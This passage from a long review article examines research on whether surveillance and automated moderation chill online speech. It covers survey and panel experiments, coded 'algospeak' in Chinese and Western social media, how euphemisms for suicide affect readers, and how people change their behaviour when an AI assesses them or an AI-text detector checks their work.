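In Karpa's data, people who followed foreign media were much more willing to answer in the first place than people who followed only domestic news, and even after the reminder they were about nine points less likely to refuse. This contradicts his claim in *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, a summary for general readers, that "the people who know the most say the least". The reminder reduced willingness to answer more among people who followed foreign media because they were more willing to begin with. Karpa acknowledges in the paper that people who followed only domestic news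 may also have been so cautious already that a reminder could hardly make them more so.

"Informed" is also a loose label for this group. Karpa counted anyone who followed at least one foreign source, including Russian, Turkish and Chinese ones, and only about a third of the Russian channels people named were openly in opposition. The reminder raised refusals by 3.9 points among people with higher education and 2.2 points among those without, but the difference was not significant.

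The promise of encryption had no measurable effect. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it. He also mentions a simpler explanation, that respondents had little reason to believe the promise because the government had already shown it could read encrypted traffic.

The reminder may also have slightly distorted the opinions that people did give. Among respondents who answered the question about the invasion, 37% of those given ordinary instructions called it justified, compared with 40% of those given the reminder. This gap could be due to chance, but a poll will overstate support for a war if the war's opponents are more likely to refuse to answer.

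Karpa measured behavior, because refusing to answer in a survey is a small way of staying silent. But refusing is private and has no consequences, while someone who drops out of a public argument can lose friends or readers. He also measured refusals within minutes of the reminder, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone was still more cautious the following week.

### Six weeks of news about monitoring in Switzerland

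The strongest test so far is *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that reminded people of dataveillance many times. It tested the idea, from Büchi's earlier model, that people communicate less freely when something makes dataveillance noticeable. The researchers recruited members of a YouGov panel in German-speaking Switzerland and contacted them every three days for six weeks in September and October 2023. They analysed data from the 827 people who responded to at least 12 of the 19 prompts. This sample matched the region's internet users in age, sex and education, which is rare in experiments on chilling effects.

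At each prompt, participants received a notification and then a short news article on a sensitive subject, such as online dating or health apps. The version they saw was chosen at random each time, with a 70% chance that it mentioned monitoring. For example, one article covered a new abortion ban in some American states. The monitoring version covered women who were deleting period-tracking apps for fear that their data would be used in connection with the ban. The researchers told participants that the study was about news consumption.

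Participants then answered three kinds of question about the article's subject. They rated on a five-point scale how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on it online. They said whether they were comfortable searching for information about it and, if so, pasted in what they found with a link. On some subjects, they also either answered a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID, or said they weren't comfortable answering it online.

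Reading about monitoring lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points on the five-point scale, with a margin of error from 0.13 to 0.21. The same average change would result if 17 people in 100 moved down a full point and nobody else moved. Women's comfort was 0.36 points lower than men's regardless of what they had read, a gap about twice as large.

The researchers reported an odds ratio of 0.87 for searching, which means that reading about monitoring multiplied the odds of searching by 0.87. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance gives odds of 1.5. If 60% of people would search after an ordinary article, the odds would fall from 1.5 to about 1.3 after an article about monitoring, and about 57% would search. The odds ratio for disclosing personal information was 0.77, which would reduce the share willing to disclose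 from 60% to about 54%.

These results are within-person comparisons of each participant's answers after articles about monitoring and after ordinary articles. A naturally reserved person is reserved in both cases, so personality cannot explain the difference. Because the articles were chosen at random, the difference is good evidence of cause and effect.

Festic and colleagues also compared participants who happened to receive more articles about monitoring over the six weeks with those who received fewer. Those who received more were less comfortable searching on average, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. The differences for sharing opinions and disclosing information were not significant. The researchers conclude that chilling effects are mainly immediate reactions, which may accumulate in the case of searching.

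The between-person test was too weak to show whether the effects accumulate. Each prompt had a 70% chance of including an article on monitoring, so almost everyone received about 13 out of 19, and there were few people with very high or very low exposure to compare. The researchers estimated that someone who always read about monitoring would be 0.42 points less comfortable sharing opinions than someone who never did, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.93 to a rise of 0.09. That is compatible both with the fall of about 0.17 expected if each article affected only the answers that immediately followed it, and with the larger fall expected if the effects built up.

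It is also unclear why comfort fell. To check that the articles were working, the researchers asked participants how closely they felt watched. After articles about monitoring, this rating rose by only 0.04 points, a quarter of the fall in comfort with sharing opinions. Participants already felt watched, with an average rating of about 3.7 out of 5, so there was limited room for a rise. The articles may also have made some subjects sound riskier to discuss. A story about women deleting their apps makes abortion sound riskier to discuss than a story about a new law does, even to someone who feels no more watched than before. The researchers left out two of the 19 subjects, household electricity and adults who groom children online, because the articles about them did not make people feel more watched.

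The opinion result is the most precise of the three, but it only reflects how comfortable participants said they were, since nobody in the experiment had to choose whether to post an opinion. The searching and disclosing measures come closer to behaviour because participants had to paste a link or reveal a fact about themselves. But they revealed it to a study run by a university they trusted, and the searching measure doesn't distinguish people who were afraid to search from people who couldn't be bothered to paste a link.

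Festic and colleagues think they probably underestimated the effect. They invited 33 participants to focus groups the following spring, and several said they were more guarded in everyday life than in the study because they trusted the researchers more than companies. That is plausible, but people who have just heard that a study was about self-censorship may remember censoring themselves more. The change in comfort also varied between individuals, from a fall of about 0.50 to a rise of about 0.17. If these changes follow a bell curve, roughly 16% of people became slightly more comfortable after reading about monitoring. The researchers suggest that some people respond to a threat to their freedom by exercising that freedom.

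### Studies that found little or no withdrawal

Festic and colleagues also review earlier research, including three studies that found little or no chilling effect. One concerned Germany's NetzDG law, which took full effect in January 2018 and required large platforms to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours or risk fines of up to 50 million euros. Sabrina Maaß and colleagues (2024) examined more than 7 million comments on ten public Facebook pages run by German parties and media outlets. In the two months after the law took effect, the share of comments that disappeared from each post rose slightly. The researchers found no other sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of the comments.

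This is the null result most relevant to everyday content moderation, because it shows what people did when platforms had reason to delete more. But the law threatened companies rather than users, and commenters have little to fear if the worst they expect is a deleted comment. The steady total number of comments could also hide a change in who was commenting. People who argue on a political party's Facebook page are probably harder to scare than most.

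Macau K. F. Mak and colleagues (2024) studied a much greater threat, the national security law that China imposed on Hong Kong in 2020. They surveyed 504 people twice and found no direct reduction in political expression on Facebook. People who opposed the government feared the law more. That fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully, and people who did so took part in politics more. They may have kept talking by limiting who could see their posts. This surprising result deserves some doubt, because the opponents with the most to fear could have left Hong Kong, closed their accounts or refused to discuss their politics with a stranger.

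Marlis Stubenvoll and Alice Binder (2024) studied 500 students in Austria, most of them women. They taught some how companies collect data and others how to protect themselves, and gave the rest no privacy lesson. Neither lesson significantly changed the students' behaviour, and those taught about data collection reported weaker chilling effects over time. Festic's participants also learned about monitoring, but from stories in which it might hurt somebody. People may become calmer when they learn how data collection works, but more careful when they read about its victims. The students were a narrow group, though, and 500 people may be too few to detect an effect as small as the Swiss one.

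Elizabeth Stoycheff (2023) showed 540 Americans a website notice about either tracking cookies or content moderation. Both notices made people feel worse, but only the tracking notice had a chilling effect. If that holds more widely, telling users that a platform removes posts would silence fewer of them than telling them that it keeps records about them. Many automated monitors both remove posts and keep records.

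### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

A single reminder of monitoring seems to stop about three in a hundred people from answering a question or searching for something. Surveys give much larger numbers. In a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users by Michael Latzer and colleagues, between 20% and 45% said they held back in various ways online because of monitoring. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the survey asked about everything people had ever held back, while the experiments measured how much more they held back after reading one more article.

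In every experiment, the comparison group already lived under monitoring and mostly knew it. Festic's participants felt watched before they opened the first article, and Karpa's respondents lived in a country that had openly intercepted their traffic. If years of knowing this had already made people more careful, both groups would be equally careful and the experiments would not detect the change. So the experiments cannot show how much people would say without monitoring, and the surveys cannot show it reliably.

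The evidence on duration is weaker still. Only Penney found a decline that lasted more than a year, and his method is the least able to separate the effect of surveillance from those of news events and seasons. Preibusch found that the change wore off within months. The Swiss experiment had mixed results. Over the six weeks, participants became about 0.23 points more comfortable sharing opinions, which exceeds the 0.17-point drop each time they read about monitoring. But they also became less willing to disclose personal facts and felt increasingly watched. Some of these changes may only reflect participants getting used to the questions.

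News about monitoring probably causes a small, immediate reaction that usually fades. The losses could still add up if new reminders arrive before people have recovered, as with repeated data scandals. No experiment has run long enough to show whether people would keep reacting or stop paying attention.

### Who holds back

Age, sex and education do not reliably predict who will withdraw. In Switzerland, women, older people and people without a university education were less comfortable speaking online whatever they had read. The researchers found no clear sign that articles about monitoring affected these groups more, although their models could test this properly only for sharing opinions. But Penney's earlier *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, which gave American internet users four hypothetical scenarios, found that younger people and women were more likely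 to say they would hold back. Women may expect to react more strongly because they are more cautious to begin with.

What people have to lose and whether they would have spoken at all probably matter more. People who never discuss politics cannot become quieter about it, and Karpa found the strongest reaction in the group readiest to talk. A small average drop could therefore mean losing a good part of the conversation on a sensitive subject. If one person in 20 comments on protests and a third of them stop, a survey of everyone would find a change of less than two percentage points.

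People under heavy suspicion do not always withdraw. Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* describes a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans in which 71% believed they were under surveillance, but 89% said they had not changed what they did online. Those respondents may have had nothing to hide, or may have become careful long before the survey.

### The experiment that would settle it

A large platform that already scans every post could answer most of these questions by telling a random selection of its users about the scanning. It could show one group a plain notice once, show a second group the same notice every month, and show a third group nothing. For a year it would count how many people in each group posted something lawful on a sensitive subject, such as abortion or a war. If posting in the first group dropped but recovered within weeks, the chill from one reminder would be temporary.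 If the gap between the second and third groups grew each month, the harm would be accumulating, as Büchi's model predicts.

The experiment would have to be large. If 10% of users post on such subjects in a given month and the notice reduces this to 9.5%, the platform would need about 55,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Big platforms routinely run tests on more people than that. The platform would also need to check whether the missing posts had moved to private messages, and to ask a sample of users what they did on other sites. Outside researchers could not easily run the same test, because they would have to ask people to install software that recorded their posts, which would remind participants that somebody was watching.

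Even this would measure only the effect of the notice. To measure the effect of the scanning, the platform would have to switch it off for a random group and tell them so. No responsible company would stop scanning for child sexual abuse, but it could stop scoring political posts. However, people who have learned to expect monitoring may not believe that it has stopped, a problem Karpa encountered in Kazakhstan.

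## Do altered words keep the discussion alive?

In the experiments on withdrawal, people counted as silent when they declined to answer a question or look something up. A woman who posts that her brother "unalived" himself is still talking, so those experiments would not count her as silent. Linguists who see algospeak as resistance would say she got her story past the software. Critics would reply that she may have obeyed a ban that does not exist, and that some of her intended readers will not have understood her. Researchers know a fair amount about which words people alter, much less about whether platforms penalise those words, and very little about how many readers don't understand the altered versions.

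### Altered captions in Chinese film recaps

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, counted altered words in 200,913 Chinese videos that retell film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels because data is easier to collect from YouTube than from Chinese platforms. Of these channels, 73 also post the same material on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually have many more followers. Film plots often involve killings, drugs and sex. The narrator says each word aloud, while the on-screen caption shows the spelling the creator chose.

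Zhao used software to read the captions off the video frames, then used a language model, GPT-4o, to find places where Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters. Creators often replace a character with the first letter of its spelling in Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese sounds in Latin letters. For example, 自杀 (*zisha*, "suicide") becomes "z杀". Zhao checked the model's suggestions by hand and kept 2,067 altered words, sorted by subject. The rate for each subject is the number of altered uses divided by all uses of the same words.

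About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word.

| Subject | Altered uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.6% |
| Superlatives and rankings, such as "most" and "first" | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.1% |

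Creators wrote even the words for killing in plain form about 19 times in 20. Across all 15 subjects, they altered about 2.7% of uses. If Douyin reliably punished the plain words, professional creators would be unlikely to use them so often. But the videos came from YouTube, and some creators may have disguised more words in the versions they posted on Douyin.

These rates also understate algospeak as a whole, because Zhao counted only Latin letters. The figures leave out creators who drop a risky word from the caption, use an emoji or swap in another Chinese character. The low figure for money therefore excludes its best-known code, 米 (*mi*, "rice").

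Names of political leaders and words about gay life hardly appear in Zhao's list. Zhao suspects that creators avoid these subjects altogether because they expect harsh censorship. Film recaps offer few occasions to mention Xi Jinping, so the list is a weak test of this explanation. But it fits the idea that people use codes mainly for subjects they consider risky enough to disguise and safe enough to raise. If so, a large number of codes for murder would be little evidence of how freely people discuss politics.

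### Whether the codes answer real rules

Many Chinese creators run their scripts through commercial programs that warn of sensitive words. Zhao took a 5% sample of the captions, restored the original words and submitted the text to two of these programs, Cizhua and Check51. At least one program flagged 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, or 36%. The programs raised 947 and 3,116 flags, mostly on words that creators had left alone.

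The other 64% of altered words were not necessarily safe, because the programs only guess at Douyin's rules. A company that sells warnings also has a reason to give plenty of them. The two programs often gave different reasons for flagging the same word. So the creators and the people who sell them advice have no shared list of banned words, and either could be wrong about any word.

Douyin says many of the supposed bans are invented. Liang Li, a vice-president of the company, said that its wording restrictions apply to people selling goods, and that terms like *mi* for money were "just rumors being spread around". Li blamed unofficial guides that list supposedly sensitive words. Douyin officials have also said their software can recognise altered words. If both statements are true, creators who write "z杀" are disguising a word they are allowed to use, and the software can recognise it anyway.

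At least one of the rules is real. China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and the authorities have penalised many online merchants under it. In 498 videos where the narrator breaks off to promote a product, Zhao found that creators altered 3.0% of superlatives and rankings, compared with 2.2% in videos without advertisements that the same channels posted on the same days. Creators were a little more careful where the law applied, but they also disguised such words where nobody was selling anything. One of Zhao's examples is a caption that alters the "first" in "first season".

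Creators altered words on most other subjects less often in videos with advertisements. They altered 2.6% of words about drugs, compared with 5.4% on the same days in videos without advertisements, and 1.3% of words about the police, compared with 3.3%. After adjusting for caption length and the channel's popularity, Zhao found that the alteration rate in videos with advertisements was 1.3 percentage points lower overall, and 3.1 points lower for the most commonly altered words. Zhao had expected people with more money at stake to be more cautious, and has no firm explanation for the result. Advertisers may prefer captions without odd spellings. Only 26 channels ran such advertisements, so a few creators' habits could account for much of the difference.

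Zhao concludes that algospeak depends on what users believe about moderation, not on what platforms actually moderate. The study supports the claim about belief, since creators disagreed with the checking programs, with Douyin and to some extent with one another. But Zhao had no data on which videos Douyin restricted, so the study cannot show how mistaken the creators were.

Douyin's rules, whatever they are, affect people who never use it. A creator who uploads the same version to every platform will write captions for the strictest one, so Chinese speakers abroad read YouTube captions with words altered to get past moderation software in China.

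### Denials and the reasons to doubt them

American and European users have similar suspicions, and companies give similar answers. In BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a YouTube spokesman says the company "does not have a list of banned or restricted words". Meta and TikTok also deny burying posts for using particular words. All three companies say they always notify users when they remove or suppress a post.

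Some words can be risky to use even when a company truthfully says it has no list of banned words. A classifier doesn't use a list, but the word "kill" in a caption may raise its score for violence. TikTok does have keyword lists, but a match may only send the video for further review, which would not make the word banned. A creator whose video is then held for review or left out of the main feed will hardly notice the difference.

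The companies have also hidden how they promote and restrict content before. Besides limiting the reach of disabled and gay users, TikTok told moderators to suppress videos by people who were "ugly" or poor, according to leaked documents. In 2023, TikTok admitted that its staff could make a chosen video go viral with a secret "heating" button. BBC News and Human Rights Watch separately found that Facebook and Instagram had restricted Palestinian users and content after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. Meta attributed the restrictions to mistakes. German news outlets found TikTok restricting LGBTQ+ hashtags and keywords, according to iMEdD's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak's grocery store*. TikTok first blamed an error, then acknowledged the problem and changed its guidelines.

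The German discovery best supports the belief in banned words because it involved actual words. The other cases show that companies have quietly favoured or buried some people and subjects, which makes general suspicion reasonable but is not evidence that TikTok penalises "dead" or "white". The Illinois News Bureau interview with the linguist Kendra Calhoun describes many disguises for "white", including emoji of white objects such as a tooth or a toilet. People used them because they believed that talking about race at all would harm their videos.

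A false belief that platforms are censoring a topic can lead people to act in ways that seem to confirm it. During the 2025 protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, thousands of users called the protests a "music festival" to get their videos past moderation software. Adam Aleksic, the linguist who wrote *Algospeak*, found no evidence that platforms were suppressing news of the protests. He told his viewers that people engaged with the "music festival" videos because they enjoyed being in on the joke, and that this spread the videos further. Other users then saw coded videos doing better than plain ones and took this as proof of censorship.

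Alex Pearlman, a comedian with millions of followers, lost several videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein when TikTok removed them on a single day. Instagram and YouTube left the same videos up. TikTok rejected his appeals and did not tell him which sentence had broken a rule. He started calling Epstein "the Island Man", though he says much of his audience won't know whom he means. He can't tell whether the name, a picture or something else in the videos caused the removals, so he doesn't know whether the code name was necessary.

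### Testing a suspected ban

Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill “unalive”*, an essay by a technology writer, suggests that the ban on words like "kill" may exist only in users' minds because nobody is willing to use them and find out. For an individual creator this reluctance is sensible. Suppose that a restriction costs a video a share *L* of its views, that an altered word loses a share *c* of viewers who don't understand it or find it silly, and that the altered word never triggers a restriction. Altering the word then brings more views whenever

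*p* > *c* / *L*

where *p* is the chance that the plain word triggers a restriction. If a restriction costs 90% of the views and "seggs" puts off 2% of viewers, the disguise pays as soon as *p* exceeds about 2%. If "the Island Man" loses 30% of viewers, it pays only when *p* exceeds 33%. Creators can therefore justify a mild respelling on a slight suspicion, and because they never post the plain word, they never learn that the suspicion was wrong. The sum treats all viewers alike, which is a serious weakness when the viewers who don't understand are the ones who most need the information.

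Some tools help users check whether a word has limited a post's visibility. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X published code in August 2026 that affects which posts appear in its main feed. X also released a tool that shows people any labels on their accounts or posts that might limit visibility. A user who suspects that a word triggers a restriction can now post it and look for a label. If there is none and the post still does badly, the most likely explanation is that readers weren't interested. But users have to trust that the tool shows every restriction, and a label on a whole post may not reveal which word caused it.

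Karg's site *Would it stay up?* uses an AI model to judge a piece of text against the written hate speech rules of nine platforms, in every version since 2022. It can show a user that the rules allow her sentence, but Karg warns that it doesn't show what the platforms actually remove. Outsiders need data from users to find that out. EFF has described how Tracking Exposed, a small group of European engineers, combined data from volunteers' browsers with automated tests to work out what platforms promoted or buried.

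Creators could test this more directly by tossing a coin before each video on a sensitive subject to choose between the plain word and the code, then comparing how often the platform removed each kind of video or kept it out of the main feed. If the platform restricted 5% of videos with plain words and 2% of those with codes, creators would need about 590 videos of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One person posting daily would need more than three years, but 20 sex educators posting daily could finish in two months. They would have to count restrictions rather than views, because the "music festival" videos show that a code can attract viewers for reasons unrelated to moderation.

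### Who loses the meaning

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) used language models in place of human readers and found that the more heavily writers disguise a message, the harder it is to recover its meaning. People misunderstand disguised words too. In 2023 the actress Julia Fox left an unsympathetic comment on a TikTok post about "mascara", a word the man who posted it was using to describe a sexual assault in terms he thought the software would allow. She didn't know what he meant, and she apologised when she found out.

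Fox understood every word of the post but missed its subject. Readers can at least see that a respelling such as "seggs" stands for something else, but they may take an ordinary word like "mascara" literally. Age also matters, as Dash finds that most people born in the twentieth century do not know "unalive" unless they have children or study the internet.

The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle makes this distinction in its policy. It publishes in 32 languages, and its staff say TikTok flags videos about drug policy or extremism almost as soon as they go up. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* reports that Deutsche Welle's journalists disguise words with symbols, numbers and asterisks. A word written as "terr*rism" is still readable. The journalists avoid euphemisms, which may make sense only in one language, culture or group.

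Deutsche Welle's staff have also had to learn the codes that other people use. Erika Marzano, its audience development manager, told iMEdD that she trained journalists to search in algospeak because they would otherwise miss some stories. The broadcaster's comment moderators have to recognise "grape" as "rape" and then work out whether the writer is a survivor or is threatening someone. A local reporter whose newsroom can't pay for such training may look for witnesses to an assault by searching for the plain word, and conclude that nobody is talking about it.

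Some stories don't reach TikTok at all. In the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*, Marzano says that TikTok's software often flags coverage of Nazi Germany and terrorism, and that when Deutsche Welle leaves a subject off TikTok, it covers that subject elsewhere. She argues that the broadcaster is therefore not censoring itself. That seems fair, since Deutsche Welle also has a website, podcasts and a newsletter, but people who get their news only from TikTok will still miss these stories.

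Health workers have a similar problem when they give harm reduction advice, which helps people who use drugs do so more safely. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* argues that coded language can blur this advice until the original message is lost, or hide it from the people it is for. Someone searching for advice about a drug is likely to type the name on the packet or the name their friends use, so they won't find a video that calls it something else, even if regular followers understand the code.

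Coded words also hide people from researchers who want to help them. Pastro, Ekstein and colleagues, in *A Novel Hashtag Density Method for Identifying Suicide and Self-Harm Content*, had to devise a new way of finding TikTok posts about self-harm because platforms often ban the explicit tags and users alter them. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* added "unalive" and other coded terms to the list of warning words it used to study what teenagers type. Researchers can add codes to such a list once they know them, but they have to keep updating it because the codes change.

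### What "unalive" does to talk about suicide

Most critics of algospeak worry about suicide in particular. They fear that a playful word makes a death seem less serious, or suggests that the real word is shameful. Hardly anyone has tested this. Dholakia's *Fluent in Algospeak* proposes an experiment in which people would rate the seriousness of the same statement in algospeak and in standard language, but gives no results. The proposal cites a 2025 pilot study by Schock and colleagues on how algospeak is changing online discussion of suicide and self-harm. Such an experiment would need to compare people who grew up with "unalive" and people who are new to it, because a teenager who has seen the word in hundreds of sad videos may not find it playful.

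The existing evidence concerns other wordings. *Language use and suicide* (Padmanathan, Biddle and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,679 adults affected by suicide about how acceptable they found various phrases. For an attempt that the person survived, respondents preferred the plain "attempted suicide", which they called clear and accurate, according to National Elf Service's *Language matters*. They rated "near miss" lowest, most often because it played down the seriousness of the attempt. Critics make the same complaint about "unalive", but the survey came out before that word was common. Respondents also volunteered, and people with strong views about language were probably more likely to take part.

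*The effect of explicit suicide language in engagement*, an Australian trial by Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, compared search-page advertisements for help that used explicit suicide wording with advertisements that didn't. *Is It Wrong to Say Suicide?* (Walter, 2025), an article on a treatment-information site, reports that people whose searches suggested a high risk clicked more often on the explicit version. This suggests that explicit wording reaches the people a helpline most wants to reach. But the researchers did not assign the advertisements at random, and a click does not mean that someone got help. The trial also didn't test coded words, only the absence of explicit ones.

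People also avoid the word "suicide" where no software monitors them. In *Words Left Unspoken*, researchers interviewed relatives and friends who were supporting someone after a suicide attempt. Some never used the word, and others used substitutes. "Unalive" may let people like these speak about suicide at all, and they might go on using it even if every platform promised that "suicide" was safe to use. By contrast, an educator who believes the plain word is better but writes "unalive" to keep her video up is giving up wording she values.

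In August 2024 the Museum of Pop Culture in Seattle changed an exhibit label to say that the musician Kurt Cobain had "un-alived himself". After complaints from fans, clinicians and bereaved people, the museum changed it back to "died by suicide" within two days, according to Walter. Museum labels aren't screened by automated filters, so the staff weren't trying to evade one. They may have thought the new word was kinder, which is how euphemisms usually spread, but at least some bereaved people disagreed.

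### Software that reads for meaning

Language models that evaluate a whole post could remove the practical reason for using coded words, since they should treat "suicide" and "unalived" the same way, whether the platform allows the subject or forbids it.

Language models can already decode many altered words. Zhao's count relied on a language model that had been shown a few dozen examples of altered Chinese, and a platform could do the same with a newer model and far more data. In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection* (Agarwal and Falade, 2026), a language model's ratings of the harm in toxic algospeak agreed substantially with experts' ratings, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That result provides little evidence about how well models judge harmless posts, which matter more to a sex educator. If a model recognised "seggs" and treated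 the altered spelling itself as a sign of wrongdoing, she would be worse off than before.

Codes may also remain somewhat useful for as long as platforms combine older tools with language models. TikTok still runs keyword lists, and the system that its researchers tested passed only a small share of videos on to a language model. If a plain word makes a video more likely to reach the model, creators still have a small reason to avoid it, even if the model usually clears the video. New codes can also work for a while. Nobody could have known from the words alone that "music festival" meant a protest, although a model that analyzed the video might have identified the protest from the marchers and their signs.

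Software that better understood altered words could restore plain speech where a subject is allowed, but end the conversation where it is forbidden. A TikTok creator who explains contraception could go back to ordinary words. A Weibo user who criticises the government through sound-alikes has no permitted wording to go back to, so if software understood her puns, she would have to stop, move to another platform or take a greater risk.

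Creators could test whether codes have become pointless on a platform by running the coin-toss test before and after it switches to language models. If they have, the gap in restrictions between plain and altered words should shrink towards zero for permitted subjects. Researchers could also repeat Zhao's count on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta is handing more of its review to language models, and compare the change there with the change on platforms that moved later. Zhao found no clear trend in the Chinese captions, but most of the channels had joined YouTube only in 2024, which is too recent to show much.

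If the gap closed and people still wrote "unalive", they would be doing so out of taste, habit or distrust. Researchers could separate these motives by telling a random half of the creators the result of the coin-toss test. Those who then returned to plain words would have been using codes out of fear, and those who didn't would either like the codes or not believe the researchers.

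## Does it matter that the watcher is a machine?

A creator who writes "unalived" to get past TikTok's software might choose her words just as carefully if a human moderator read every post, since she would lose the same video either way. By Schauer's reasoning, only the chance and severity of a penalty should matter. Several researchers have tested this by telling some people that software would judge them and others that a person would, with the same rewards for both. The two groups behaved differently, usually by a modest amount, and much of the difference depended on what people thought the software would favor.

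### Describing oneself to software

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them, typically for a job or a college place, stressed their analytical traits and played down intuition and emotion. This is a form of conformity, which the researchers call the AI assessment effect.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to an invented college. They read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task, then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a seven-point scale. Those expecting an AI averaged 6.00 on the analytical statements and 4.20 on the intuitive ones, compared with 5.59 and 4.82 for those expecting a person. Participants had nothing to gain from their answers and did not do the task.

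Another study offered a real reward, a place in a selective pool of research participants. The 1,789 applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical attributes, so the total was 10 if all four came first, 26 if they came last and 18 for an even mixture. The median total was 18 among people who expected a person to judge them and 16 among those who expected an algorithm. Moving one analytical attribute up two places is enough to produce that difference.

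Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI values analysis above feeling. In the college study, people rated the emphasis on analysis at 5.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.19 for the human assessor. To test this explanation, the researchers asked some participants in a later ranking study to write down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. These participants had a median score of 20, the same as people facing a human, compared with 18 for those who had kept their assumptions.

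In another experiment, the researchers told participants it was a "misjudgment" to think algorithms ignored emotion and asked them to give a reason why. These participants ranked their analytical traits even lower than people facing a human did. The instruction nearly told them what to emphasise, so the reversal may be partly obedience. Still, a general dislike of machines would not explain why a few sentences about the algorithm's abilities changed how people described themselves.

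The researchers also simulated how the effect could change hiring. They asked 1,138 people to describe themselves twice, at least four days apart, and varied whether the assessor was an AI or a person. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking, 27% of participants would have qualified when an AI assessed them but not when a person did. Some of them probably crossed the cutoff by chance, because people's answers vary a little from week to week.

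An employer who hired the ten highest scorers would see less change, because the ranking stays the same if everyone shifts equally. But in a representative sample of Americans, younger adults shifted more than older ones, which would affect a ranking too. When participants learned that an AI would do the first round and a human would make the final decision, their median was between the medians for an AI alone and a human alone, so keeping a person in charge helps only partly.

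### Working under software

Monitoring by software also affected how much people produced in two experiments reported in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024). Groups of students on video calls listed ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was an account the researchers had set up for the study. After three minutes, every group received a message saying it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on a list of attractions.

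In the first experiment the human assistant spoke to the students while the supposed AI sent text, so the researchers ran a second in which both sent written messages and stayed for the whole call. Students monitored by the supposed AI still complained more and produced fewer ideas. They also felt less free, which seemed to explain the complaints but not the smaller number of ideas. One student objected that the AI "went off" when people were just trying to think. People may be more irritated by an automatic message that ignores the circumstances than by the same message from an assistant who could have noticed them.

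Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) come closest to separating the effect of the watcher from the effect of the consequences in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, and told each worker that either ChatGPT or a graduate would judge the captions. Any caption ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar. Because the number of bonuses was fixed, workers had no reason to care whether their judge was strict or lenient.

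| Experiment | Measure | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek, first | Ideas per student | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| | Students who criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| Schlund and Zitek, second | Ideas per student | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| | Students who criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| Almog and colleagues | Characters per caption | 251 | 229 |
| | Seconds per caption | 85 | 94 |
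| | Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |

Workers judged by ChatGPT wrote more in less time and pasted in text twice as often as workers judged by a person. ChatGPT gave their captions lower scores than those written for a human judge, while human graders gave them slightly higher scores. Once the researchers adjusted for length, both ChatGPT and the human graders gave higher scores to the captions written for a human judge.

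Twenty-six workers pasted text in 18 or more of the 20 rounds and did about three-quarters of all the pasting, so the gap in pasting depends heavily on which group those few people were in. Almog and colleagues suggest that workers also care about a judge's approval for its own sake. Those with a human judge said that a high score would make them happier, apart from the money.

People do not always prefer a human watcher. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either software or a person analysed their calls. When the purpose was to rate their performance, people felt less free under software than under a person. When the purpose was to help them improve, the difference disappeared. Schlund and Zitek also cite Raveendhran and Fast (2021), who found that people felt freer when software alone tracked their behaviour and gave them feedback than when a human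 delivered the feedback. Software may misread people, but it doesn't think less of them. Which of these matters more probably depends on whether the judgment has other consequences.

### Writing so as not to sound like a machine

AI-text detectors estimate from the wording whether a chatbot wrote a text, so they give honest students a reason to change how they write even when nobody objects to what they are saying. *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* (Jacobs) reports that a checker on a school laptop flagged a pupil's essay about a Kurt Vonnegut story, apparently because of the word "devoid". Techdirt (2026) quotes a student of the writing instructor Dadland Maye who repeatedly rewrote her own work to avoid a flag. "I revise and revise," she said. "It takes too much time."

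Others collect evidence in advance. To Vima's *Students are humanizing their writing by putting it through AI* describes Claire Krieger, a student at Fordham University in New York, who runs every paper through detectors before handing it in. Her professor used a different detector, which flagged a sentence she says she wrote herself. In 2025 *The New York Times* described students who made hours-long screen recordings of themselves doing homework in case someone accused them of using AI.

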